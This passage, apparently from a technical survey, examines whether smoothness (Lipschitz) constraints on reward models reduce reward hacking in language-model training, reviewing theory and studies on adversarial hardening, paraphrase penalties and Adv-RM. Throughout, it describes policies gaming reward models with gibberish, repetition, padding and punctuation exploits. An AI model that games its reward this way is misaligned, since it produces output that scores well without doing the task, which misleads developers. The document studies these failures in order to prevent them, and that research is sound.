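| 95% | 2.94 | 589 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 919 |

A limit of 589 points rules out almost nothing, since the gibberish that exploited a leading reward model beat GPT-5's answers by only about 26 points. A constant low enough to hold 200-edit differences to 10 points would make the reward model give "42" and "43" almost the same score. So no single constant in edit distance can both limit exploitation and separate right answers from wrong ones that differ by a single character.

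A reward model may still need a steep slope when distance is measured between embeddings. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) suggests studying how far adding "not" to a sentence moves its contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. If they move by only 0.1, the reward model needs a slope of 29 points per unit of distance to express a 95 percent preference for one sentence over the other.

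### Credit for near misses

If the correct solution scores 10 and L is 0.5, the solution ending in "43" must score at least 9.5, so a policy can get 95 percent of that score without getting any answers right. This matters most on hard problems. If a policy is right 30 percent of the time and otherwise writes near misses like this one, getting every answer right would raise its average score by at most 0.35 points. If the reward model mistakenly gives 0.6 points for a confident closing sentence, learning to write that sentence is much easier and raises the score more.

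A gap of 0.5 can still be enough if the reward has no other errors. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct solution over a near miss by e^5, or about 148, which raises the share of correct solutions from 30 percent to 98 percent. But it amplifies reward errors by the same exponent. If the wrong solutions read more fluently and the reward model scores them 0.5 points too high as a result, correct solutions lose their advantage. If the error is 1 point, the optimal policy divides the odds of a correct solution by 148.

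Accuracy on ordinary comparisons can hide the effect of a smoothness limit. Two independently written answers might be 150 edits apart, so L = 0.5 would allow a gap of 75 points, far more than any rater's preference requires. The limit affects only close pairs. If two solutions are one edit apart and raters prefer the correct one 95 percent of the time, the average training loss on that pair can't fall below 0.50 with L = 0.5. Without the limit it could reach 0.20, and a model that scored both solutions equally would have a loss of 0.69. A test set with few close pairs would barely show the difference, but a policy in training may produce many of them.

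### Ranking without a steep slope

A tighter smoothness limit makes a reward model less confident but doesn't necessarily change which answer it ranks higher. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) make this argument for classifiers in *Pay attention to your loss*. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its outputs by L gives a network with constant 1 that picks the same class for every input. They also prove that a function with constant 1 can represent essentially any boundary between two classes. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with constant 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96 percent accuracy, which is possible only by memorizing the images.

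Lipschitz networks can therefore classify accurately, contrary to common belief. But Béthune and colleagues note that the rescaled network is exactly as vulnerable to attacks as the original, because any change to the input that flips one network's decision also flips the other's. Rescaling a reward model's scores together with β likewise leaves every exploit in place.

The size of each reward score also matters, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average score. Béthune and colleagues concede that Lipschitz networks lack expressive power for regression, where the output has to match a particular number. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns a true reward of 5, while a risky one earns 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. The cautious strategy is better, because the risky one averages only 4. If each failure of the risky strategy is one edit from a success and L is 0.5, a reward model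 that scores the successes at 8 must score the failures at 7.5 or more. The risky strategy then averages at least 7.75 and the policy chooses it, even though the reward model could still rank every pair of answers correctly.

The function that Béthune and colleagues use to represent a boundary has another weakness as a reward. It scores each input by its distance from the boundary, with a positive sign in one class and a negative sign in the other. If distance is measured in edits, a correct solution's score is roughly the number of edits needed to make it wrong. If the grader checks only the result that appears most often, a solution that states the correct result once is one edit from being wrong, while a solution that states it nine times is five edits away and scores about five times as high. A policy trained on this reward would learn to repeat its result, even though the reward separates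 right from wrong perfectly.

In practice, the accuracy of a Lipschitz classifier depends heavily on its training loss. The logistic loss approaches zero only as the correct class's lead over the others grows without limit, which a network with a limited slope can't achieve. Béthune and colleagues multiply the network's output by a number τ, called the temperature, before computing the loss. When τ is small, the loss is almost linear, so widening a large lead reduces it about as much as correcting an error. They prove that a network trained only for the largest average lead can have an error rate close to 50 percent, even when the classes never overlap. When τ is large, the loss depends mostly on errors. With a suitable τ, a small convolutional network reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

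A developer could do the same with a reward model. With τ = 5.9, a gap of 0.5 points corresponds to a 95 percent preference, so the model can fit the raters' choices with L = 0.5. But the scores are then no longer log-odds, and multiplying them by 5.9 to recover the log-odds brings the slope back to 2.94 per edit.

Smoothness may improve accuracy on new data, which would partly offset these costs. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for networks with Lipschitz constant 1, the training loss converges to the test loss as the dataset grows. When the classifier must also decide by a margin, their bound on the number of examples needed does not depend on the network's size. This could help when a large reward model has few comparisons to learn from, if the true preferences are also smooth under the chosen distance measure.

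### Training a transformer with an enforced bound

Rescaling shows what Lipschitz networks can represent, but a developer who wants a certificate has to train a network under constraints that make its Lipschitz constant provable. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 145 million parameters this way. They removed layer normalization. They also scaled down the attention scores, which makes attention Lipschitz as long as its inputs stay bounded. They replaced each residual connection with a weighted average that puts weight 1/N on the new output and the rest on the old input, where N is the number of layers. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen maximum.

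Across 2,400 small training runs, the Muon optimizer gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the usual choice. Each Muon update has a known maximum norm, so a constraint can reliably cancel the growth it causes. The spectral soft cap, one of the constraints Newhouse and colleagues designed, mainly shrinks the directions that a matrix stretches most, while ordinary spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix.

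They then trained the 145-million-parameter models on internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of next tokens in held-out text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.28 | 160 |
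| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.57 | 292 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 4.13 | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.05 | 14 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens. For the baseline, the equivalent number is 27. Matching the baseline took four times as many training tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee. (Another account of the same experiments gives a bound of 600 for the 21 percent model, so that figure is less certain than the contrast.)

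These numbers don't apply directly to reward models, because predicting the next token is a different task from comparing answers. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so a constrained reward model would probably have to start from a constrained language model. A language model that predicts text this poorly is unlikely to detect a subtle error in a proof.

Newhouse and colleagues' bound also uses a different distance from edit distance, namely the largest movement of any single token's vector. Token embeddings have a norm of at most 1, so two texts of the same length can be at most 2 apart. For a reward model, a bound of 10 would therefore limit the score difference between any two such texts to 20 points, but replacing a single token could change the score by all 20. The bound could allow a 95 percent preference between "42" and "43" if their embeddings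 were at least 0.29 apart. It would work much like a cap on the range of scores, with little added protection against narrow spikes.

The loss of accuracy probably comes mostly from the constraints used to prove the bound, since a bound of 10 leaves room for fairly sharp distinctions. Limiting every weight matrix to a norm of 1 restricts the network in ways that a limit on the slope of the finished function would not.

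Some smaller experiments support this explanation. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers that both reached about 45 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, while the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, about 500 times lower. The network with the lower bound gave the correct class a lower probability on unaltered images but kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks. On a small Shakespeare dataset, a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 had a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. Shallow networks with modest accuracy can therefore be smooth without performing worse. The bound rises quickly with depth unless the weight norms stay at 1, and Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the constraint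 settings.

### How loose are the bounds?

The network may be far less steep than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. To reach that bound with the stretching spread evenly, each of the 24 blocks would have to stretch distances by a factor of 100 billion, always in the direction that the next block stretches most. Newhouse and colleagues found that no activation exceeded 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the baseline. The bound assumes that activations grow as much as the weights permit, so these small values suggest that the true constant is far lower. This evidence is indirect, because a network's activations can be small while its output changes quickly.

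*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models compressed to very low precision, pairs the loose layer-by-layer upper limit on a model's steepest slope with a lower limit, the steepest slope found in a sample of inputs. The lower limit better reflects typical behavior, but it gives little assurance about the atypical responses that policy optimization finds.

Measurements of attention layers show the same difference between ordinary and worst-case inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that the local Lipschitz constant grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens on real text, but as the square root on adversarial inputs. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore raises the constant about threefold on real text and tenfold on adversarial inputs. An optimized policy may produce text between these two cases.

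Later research has mostly improved individual components. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax function in attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and measures values as high as 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2. Even if this halved the contribution of each of 24 attention layers, it would only reduce a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to about 10²⁵⁷. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that an optimizer designed to control the Lipschitz constant helped language models learn artificial languages unlike any human one, so such control can sometimes help performance. Hu and colleagues kept improving results on images by enlarging their Lipschitz networks, but those networks contain no attention. None of this work has produced a language model with both a small proven bound and accuracy near the baseline.

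### The universal law of robustness

Smoothness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that learns from n examples, each described by d numbers. Fitting n arbitrary labels takes roughly n parameters. They prove that fitting them with a smooth function takes roughly n · d. More precisely, if the model fits noisy labels better than the noise should allow, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

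L ≥ √(n · d / p).

The proof starts from a single function with Lipschitz constant L. When the input dimension d is high, such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it rarely takes clearly different values on two random examples. The probability that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

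With 100,000 examples and 40 dimensions, L = 1 requires about 4 million parameters, and L = 0.1 requires about 400 million. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can't be made much stronger, because in typical cases a network can achieve a constant L with roughly n · d parameters by placing a small bump around each example. Training a large smooth network and then distilling it into a small one doesn't avoid the requirement unless the large network is exponentially large.

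The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine them.
- The parameters have limited size, and small changes to them change the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their averages, or come from a mixture of groups that each satisfy it.
- The model's error is the average squared difference between its output and the label.

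Bubeck and Sellke also estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on their guess about how many dimensions the images effectively vary in, which they take to be far fewer than the number of pixels.

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2023), Wu, Huang and Zhang drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that the inputs lie within a bounded region. The limit weakens to √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples may be enough for a smooth fit. They also prove a limit of order n^(1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions, that holds for models of any size. As more examples fill a bounded space, some of them must lie close together, and if noise gives two neighbors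 different labels, only a steep function can fit both. With 100,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3.2 in 10 dimensions but only 1.3 in 40, so this limit matters mainly for data with few dimensions.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification. This brings the law closer to the logistic loss that reward models use.

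### Does the law apply to reward models?

The law restricts only models that fit the labels with an error below the noise level. Preference labels are very noisy because raters often disagree. Suppose that 75 percent of raters prefer the first of two answers, and code each choice as +1 or −1. The labels then have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. A reward model that predicts 0.5 for such pairs has an average squared error of 0.75, which equals the noise level, so the law does not limit its smoothness. To reach an error of 0.65, the model would have to memorize which raters disagreed with the majority.

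A good reward model estimates how strongly raters prefer an answer. Developers have no reason to want it to reproduce each rater's accidental choices, which would add more errors for a policy to exploit. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid their conclusion, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

Even for a reward model that overfits, the size of the limit is unclear because nobody knows the effective dimension of text. For 100,000 comparisons and a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives a minimum L of about 0.02 if responses effectively vary in 40 dimensions. The minimum is about 5 if every coordinate of a 500-token response counts, with 4,096 numbers per token. These values apply to labels between −1 and 1 and inputs scaled to a length of about 1, and they leave out the unknown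 constants.

A small Lipschitz constant L can conceal another risk of overfitting, which More and colleagues describe. Suppose a model's training error is below the noise level and an attacker may move each input by at most ρ. The attack can change the output by at most L · ρ, so when this product is small, the training error stays low even under attack. On new examples, the error can't be below the noise level. With a noise level of 0.75, a training error of 0.65 and L · ρ = 0.01, the average squared error under attack is at least 0.08 higher on new examples than on the training set. A developer who tests a smooth reward model only on its own training comparisons could therefore overestimate its robustness.

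A smoothness constraint can reduce a reward model's accuracy even if the model avoids overfitting, and the law doesn't rule this out. When two answers differ by one edit, almost all raters may still prefer the same one. That preference isn't noise, so the model needs a steep slope between the two answers even with early stopping or more parameters.

### What a Lipschitz transformer can approximate

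If the true reward is smooth, a suitable transformer can approximate it as closely as desired without being steeper. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove the first theorem of this kind in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*. Their transformer reads a query token and a context, which they treat as a distribution over tokens. The theorem covers functions that return a single number and have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query and C in the context, where the distance between contexts is the Wasserstein distance. For any such function on a bounded domain and any error tolerance, some transformer of their design stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the domain and satisfies the same two Lipschitz limits.

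Their attention layer subtracts a weighted average of the context from the query, scaled by a step size. This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function, so it never increases the distance between two queries if the step size is small enough. The proof then builds complicated functions from simple ones by taking maximums and minimums, which never raise the Lipschitz constant. This approach works only for single-number outputs, which are all a reward model needs.

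The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but doesn't show that training can find it or how large it must be. Furuya and colleagues consider only networks of their design that satisfy the required limits, and the design alone doesn't guarantee the chosen constant C. Each layer's largest safe step size also depends on the range of inputs reaching that layer, which they say is difficult to estimate. They name tractable bounds as a next step toward practical certificates. They also cite a separate design, then under review, for an attention layer with a constant of 1.

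A distribution over tokens doesn't capture word order unless the embeddings encode position. Without position information, repeating a whole response leaves the distribution unchanged, so a reward model can't reward or penalize the repetition through the context.

The theorem also excludes true rewards that jump at a single edit, unless C is large. In a context of 200 tokens, each token carries 1/200 of the probability, so if the embeddings have a norm of at most 1, replacing one token moves the distribution by at most 0.01. If the changed digit lies in the context, the reward model needs a C of at least 294 to prefer "42" to "43" with 95 percent probability. Replacing every token can move the distribution by 2, so with that C the reward may change by up to 589 points, the same limit as under edit distance.

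## Do smoother reward models reduce hacking in language model training?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language policy against a reward model with a proven Lipschitz bound, probably in part because models with small proven bounds are inaccurate. Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with such a bound, and it predicted only 21 percent of next tokens correctly. A reward model built on it would make so many mistakes that we could learn little about smoothness from a policy that failed.

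The evidence is therefore indirect, because it comes from methods that make a reward model's scores steadier without proving a limit on how sharply they can change. Some related methods are further from a test of smoothness. Discretized rewards remove small score differences wherever they occur, and *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers the policy's training toward flatter regions instead of smoothing the reward.

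### Hardening a reward model against edits

The most detailed comparison comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on human and AI preferences, each time adding one extra term to the usual loss:

- **Simple edits:** make one random change to a response, such as deleting a character or repeating a word, and penalize the reward model if the score rises.
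- **Gradient-guided swaps:** do the same after replacing a token with one that the model's gradients predict will raise the score.
- **Inserted sentences:** do the same after adding an unrelated sentence.
- **Embedding-space training:** move the token embeddings a distance of at most ε in a direction that increases the loss, and train on the moved input as well as the original.
- **Paraphrase consistency:** penalize the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

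Penalizing only a rise in score is different from requiring smoothness. If y′ is the edited version of y, the penalty for simple edits, swaps and inserted sentences is

max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

This penalty is zero whenever the edit lowers the score, even by 50 points. A reward model can therefore incur no penalty and still have a very large Lipschitz constant. The penalty trains the model not to raise the score when a response is damaged, which is closer to accuracy than to smoothness.

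Paraphrase consistency and embedding-space training are the two methods closest to a smoothness constraint. Paraphrase consistency penalizes a change in score when a response is paraphrased, whether the score rises or falls. Embedding-space training works roughly like a gradient penalty, because the worst change of length ε to the embedding raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient.

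To test the models, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones that every model in the comparison had ranked correctly. A search program then tried to edit each bad response so that it outscored the good one. It could take up to 512 steps and try 256 variants at each, for a maximum of about 131,000 variants per response. The table shows how often it succeeded, in percent. For plausible word swaps, a language model proposed replacements that fit the context. The inserted-sentence column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good response, and the last column gives average accuracy on two preference benchmarks.

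| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Embedding-space | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
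| Paraphrase consistency | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

The combined model used every method except paraphrase consistency, which the researchers left out because it helped so little. Accuracy hardly changed with any of the methods, whereas proven bounds greatly reduce it.

The two methods closest to smoothness helped least against all three editing attacks, though they did slow the attacks down. If every failed attack is counted as 512 edits, the search needed an average of 98 simple edits to fool the ordinary model, 128 with paraphrase consistency, 148 with embedding-space training and 276 with the combined method.

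This is weak evidence against smoothness, though, because the smoothing was very light. The paraphrase penalty had a weight of about 0.001, so even a 3-point gap between two paraphrases' scores added only about 0.009 to a loss of roughly 0.17. The penalty on simple edits had a weight of 0.5. In embedding-space training, ε was about 0.0001, almost certainly far less than the distance between token embeddings. The researchers chose these medium settings because they gave the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. They required even the strongest settings to keep that loss below the ordinary model's, so they never tested smoothing strong enough to reduce accuracy on those pairs.

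Within that limit, more smoothing brought no clear benefit. At the strongest setting, simple-edit attacks still succeeded 92.3 percent of the time with paraphrase consistency and 85.7 percent with embedding-space training. Training on gradient-guided swaps at its strongest setting cut the success rate to 30.3 percent, and average accuracy was 62.8 percent.

Of the attacks, plausible word swaps most resemble what a policy does, because the result stays fairly readable. They still succeeded against the combined model 97 percent of the time, although the average number of swaps rose from 49 to 83. Some of the swaps may have improved the response. The number of swaps suggests that the attack doesn't rely on sharp jumps in reward. If the good response leads by 3 points, closing the gap in 49 swaps takes an average gain of 0.06 points per swap, which a cap of 0.1 points per word would allow.

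Success rates also depend heavily on how extensively the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues trained a document-retrieval model on simple edits, then attacked it with two versions of the search. The smaller version, with up to 128 steps and 64 variants per step, succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the full search. A low success rate in a test like this can therefore overstate how well a reward model will withstand reinforcement learning.

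### Training policies against the hardened models

The same study then trained policies with reinforcement learning, using either the ordinary reward model or the combined one at medium or high strength. It rescaled each reward model's scores by their mean and standard deviation on the untrained policy's responses, so differences in units don't affect the comparison.

Gemini 3 Flash then compared the responses of the finished 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the policy named first. β is the strength of the KL penalty.

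| Comparison | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs. untrained policy | 55.5 / 5.3 / 39.2 | 52.5 / 7.3 / 40.3 |
| Combined, medium vs. untrained policy | 57.5 / 4.1 / 38.4 | 55.4 / 7.2 / 37.4 |
| Combined, high vs. untrained policy | 57.7 / 5.0 / 37.3 | 55.1 / 7.8 / 37.1 |
| Combined, medium vs. ordinary reward model | 46.3 / 11.1 / 42.6 | 46.1 / 14.0 / 39.9 |
| Combined, high vs. ordinary reward model | 46.5 / 11.0 / 42.5 | 45.8 / 15.3 / 38.9 |

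The combined reward models produced better policies in every comparison. The differences in the judge's scores were statistically significant but small. Leaving out ties, policies trained with the combined models won 52 to 54 percent of direct comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary model. The results for medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

The policies also tended to drift less. KL divergence per token was highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with the medium-strength model and lowest with the high-strength one. A smoother reward model would produce this pattern, but so would one that gives fewer undeserved points, and Tamber and colleagues did not measure the slope of any of their reward models.

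Less drift alone doesn't explain the better responses. Doubling β also limits drift, but it lowered the win rate of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model from 55.5 to 52.5 percent. Accuracy on standard comparisons doesn't account for the whole gain either. The high-strength 8-billion-parameter model produced a better policy than the ordinary one, even though its loss on held-out pairs was slightly higher (0.158 compared with 0.157) and its benchmark accuracy was almost the same (67.1 and 66.9 percent).

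The experiment is less informative about strong optimization. Loosening the KL penalty improved the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, so further optimization was probably not yet harming it. Hardening's average lead, on the judge's scale of −2 to 2, fell from 0.10 at β = 0.02 to 0.07 at β = 0.01. This difference may be due to chance, but if hardening protects against overoptimization, its lead should have grown as the penalty loosened.

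The gain also can't be attributed to smoothness. Only the combined models went through reinforcement learning, and three of their four ingredients penalize rises in score without limiting the slope. Paraphrase consistency was not one of the four. Testing whether embedding-space training or paraphrase consistency helps a policy would require separate runs with each, at several strengths.

### Consistency under rewording

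A much heavier paraphrase penalty gave more encouraging results. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (*reWordBench*, 2025) first measured how easily harmless changes disrupt existing reward models. They altered pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and meaningless comments in computer code.

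All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the harsher changes. In the original mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, because the model had partly learned to recognize the box. Some changes shifted the scores a lot without altering the ranking.

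Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on numerical ratings s, with the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where y′ is a paraphrase of the response y and α is 10. A gap between paraphrases therefore costs ten times as much as an equally large error in the rating. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone. Each cell gives the accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

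| Test set | Original responses (%) | Altered responses (%) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from the original to the altered responses in every case, but it also lowered accuracy on the original responses by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both the original and the altered responses, and its accuracy dropped less because it started lower.

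The benefit extended well beyond paraphrases. On ordinary chat, the drop in ranking accuracy from all other changes shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points, even though the model had never trained on them. On hard chat, the drop from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. Training on the paraphrases as extra examples, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less than the penalty did. These results measure ranking accuracy, so the model could not have achieved them by compressing its scores.

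They are also compatible with the weak result for paraphrase consistency in the study by Tamber and colleagues. Their search tries thousands of edits and keeps the ones that raise the score, whereas the changes in *reWordBench* are the same for every reward model and are not chosen to expose its errors. The search can therefore find edits that still raise the score despite the penalty. The weights on the penalties also differed by a factor of about 10,000, though the two studies used different losses and score scales.

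Wu and colleagues tested whether steadier scores led to better responses by using each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model, and by fine-tuning the language model on responses picked this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used as the judge, preferred the results from the reward model with the paraphrase penalty in every setting, with win rates of up to 59 percent. Among pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the win rates were 58 and 57 percent for best-of-64 sampling on two sets of prompts, and 52 percent after fine-tuning. Each of these figures came from 100 to 250 pairs, so 52 percent is indistinguishable from a tie.

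Choosing the best of 64 responses is mild optimization, about 3.2 nats by the usual formula, whereas Gao and colleagues followed best-of-n sampling to about 10. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning. The same model wrote the training paraphrases and served as the judge, so the test was not fully independent. The results do support the claim that a paraphrase penalty can improve the choice among responses that an ordinary language model would already write.

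### Searching for exploits with a second policy

Instead of making the reward steadier everywhere, developers can look for the responses that a policy would exploit and teach the reward model to reject them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, r₁ and r₂, and trains an adversarial policy to find responses on which they disagree. When r₁ gives a response more than the average score for its prompt, the adversary receives

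r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

with λ set to about 10. Responses below that average earn it much less. The adversary therefore looks for text that r₁ rates well and r₂ rates very badly, which is a sign that r₁ is wrong.

The researchers add about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, pairing each with an ordinary response that scored above average and labeling the ordinary one as preferred. They then train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the process once, after which the adversary no longer succeeds.

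The attack exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did not heavily penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward sometimes scored text without punctuation too highly.

Adv-RM works differently from smoothing. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 2 points higher when its punctuation is removed. A smoothness constraint can shrink that gap toward zero, but it can't make the punctuated answer score higher. Adv-RM trains the reward model to score the unpunctuated version lower, which may require a steep drop in reward over a few edits. Its success would therefore not be evidence that a low Lipschitz constant helps.

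Adv-RM's reinforcement learning results are still the clearest in this group, because Bukharin and colleagues kept training well past the point where ordinary reward models failed. In one setup, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model, training against an ordinary reward model gave its best result after about 50 steps. The policy trained with Adv-RM continued past that point with little sign of reward hacking. Its best gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline.

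In a second setup, with real preference data and language models as judges, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. This slower decline is valuable because, in practice, developers can't directly see when the true reward peaks. If they could, they could stop the ordinary run there and lose little.

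Adv-RM scored 84.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary training, so the gain did not come from a visibly more accurate reward model. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as an ordinary run.

Bukharin and colleagues found that a simpler method came fairly close to Adv-RM's performance, though it was less stable in long runs. It trains the reward model to reject responses that were written for other prompts. This method doesn't smooth the reward either, which makes it more plausible that a reward model resists exploitation mainly by learning which unfamiliar responses are bad.

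### Limiting extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the length of the vectors inside the reward model. The last layer computes a score as W · h, where h is the vector the language model produces for the whole response and W is a vector of weights. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score grows, and making h longer is one way to enlarge that lead. Hong and colleagues found that the lengths of these vectors become widely spread during training, and they identify this spread as the main source of poor performance on unfamiliar inputs.

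Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. The usual loss allows the scores for one prompt to be far higher than those for another. The penalty discourages this, and in the experiments it reduced extreme scores and the spread in vector lengths.

None of this bounds the slope. Scores of 50 and −50 also sum to zero, even if the two responses differ by one word. Shorter vectors limit the range of the scores, because |W · h| can't exceed the length of W times the length of h. But almost identical texts can still have short vectors that point in opposite directions. So the method is closer to a soft limit on the range than to a smoothness constraint.

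Reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models of this kind shortened responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 40 percent and raised the win rate by 7 percent. The reward models also improved by more than 5 percent on difficult preference comparisons. In controlled experiments with a synthetic gold model, policies trained on the regularized reward models agreed better with the gold model than those trained on ordinary ones.

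Much shorter answers with a higher win rate suggest that the policy had stopped padding its answers. Padding raises the reward gradually, so a cap on the reward model's slope would hardly limit it. But more accurate reward models could also explain part of the improvement. Hong and colleagues define overoptimization as the reward model's accuracy rising on data like its training set while falling on new prompts or on responses from new language models. A reward model that generalizes better by this measure does not necessarily withstand more optimization before a policy exploits its errors, and win rates for finished policies can't show when the true reward would have begun to fall.

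### Smoothing from one token to the next

Only one of these methods, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, has an explicit smoothness term. It smooths scores from token to token within a response, which matters little for reward hacking. An ordinary reward model gives a score after every token, but developers train and use only the last score, and the earlier ones are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the earlier scores to predict the final one.

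Write r_k for the score after k tokens and r_K for the final score. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

- Smoothness: the sum of (r_{k−1} − r_k)² over all tokens
- Lookahead: the sum of (r_k − r_K)² over all tokens before the last

Both penalties adjust only the earlier score, with the later one held fixed as the target. The policy receives only the final score as its reward, so the penalties affect that reward only indirectly, through the parameters that all the scores share.

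A strict version of the smoothness term, in which no token could change the running score by more than δ, would give a Lipschitz bound, though under an unusual distance. Two responses with the same opening have the same running score until they diverge, so their final scores could differ by at most δ times the total number of tokens after that point in both responses. Changing the last digit of a solution would then allow only a very small difference, while changing the first word would allow a difference of hundreds of δ, even if all the other words stayed the same.

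The penalty doesn't set such a limit, because it reduces only the average step. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared step fell from 9.18 to 0.06, so a typical step shrank from about 3 points to about 0.25. Large jumps remained where there was a reason for them in the text. When a model listed the Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, the running score dropped sharply at the wrong number. The score also often jumps by a large amount at the token that ends a response, because until then the response can still go wrong or recover.

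This kind of smoothness is attractive in a reward model because the reward changes little across filler words but sharply at mistakes. At the chosen settings, accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 92.5 percent. With the smoothness penalty alone, at 100 times its chosen weight, it fell to 87.3 percent.

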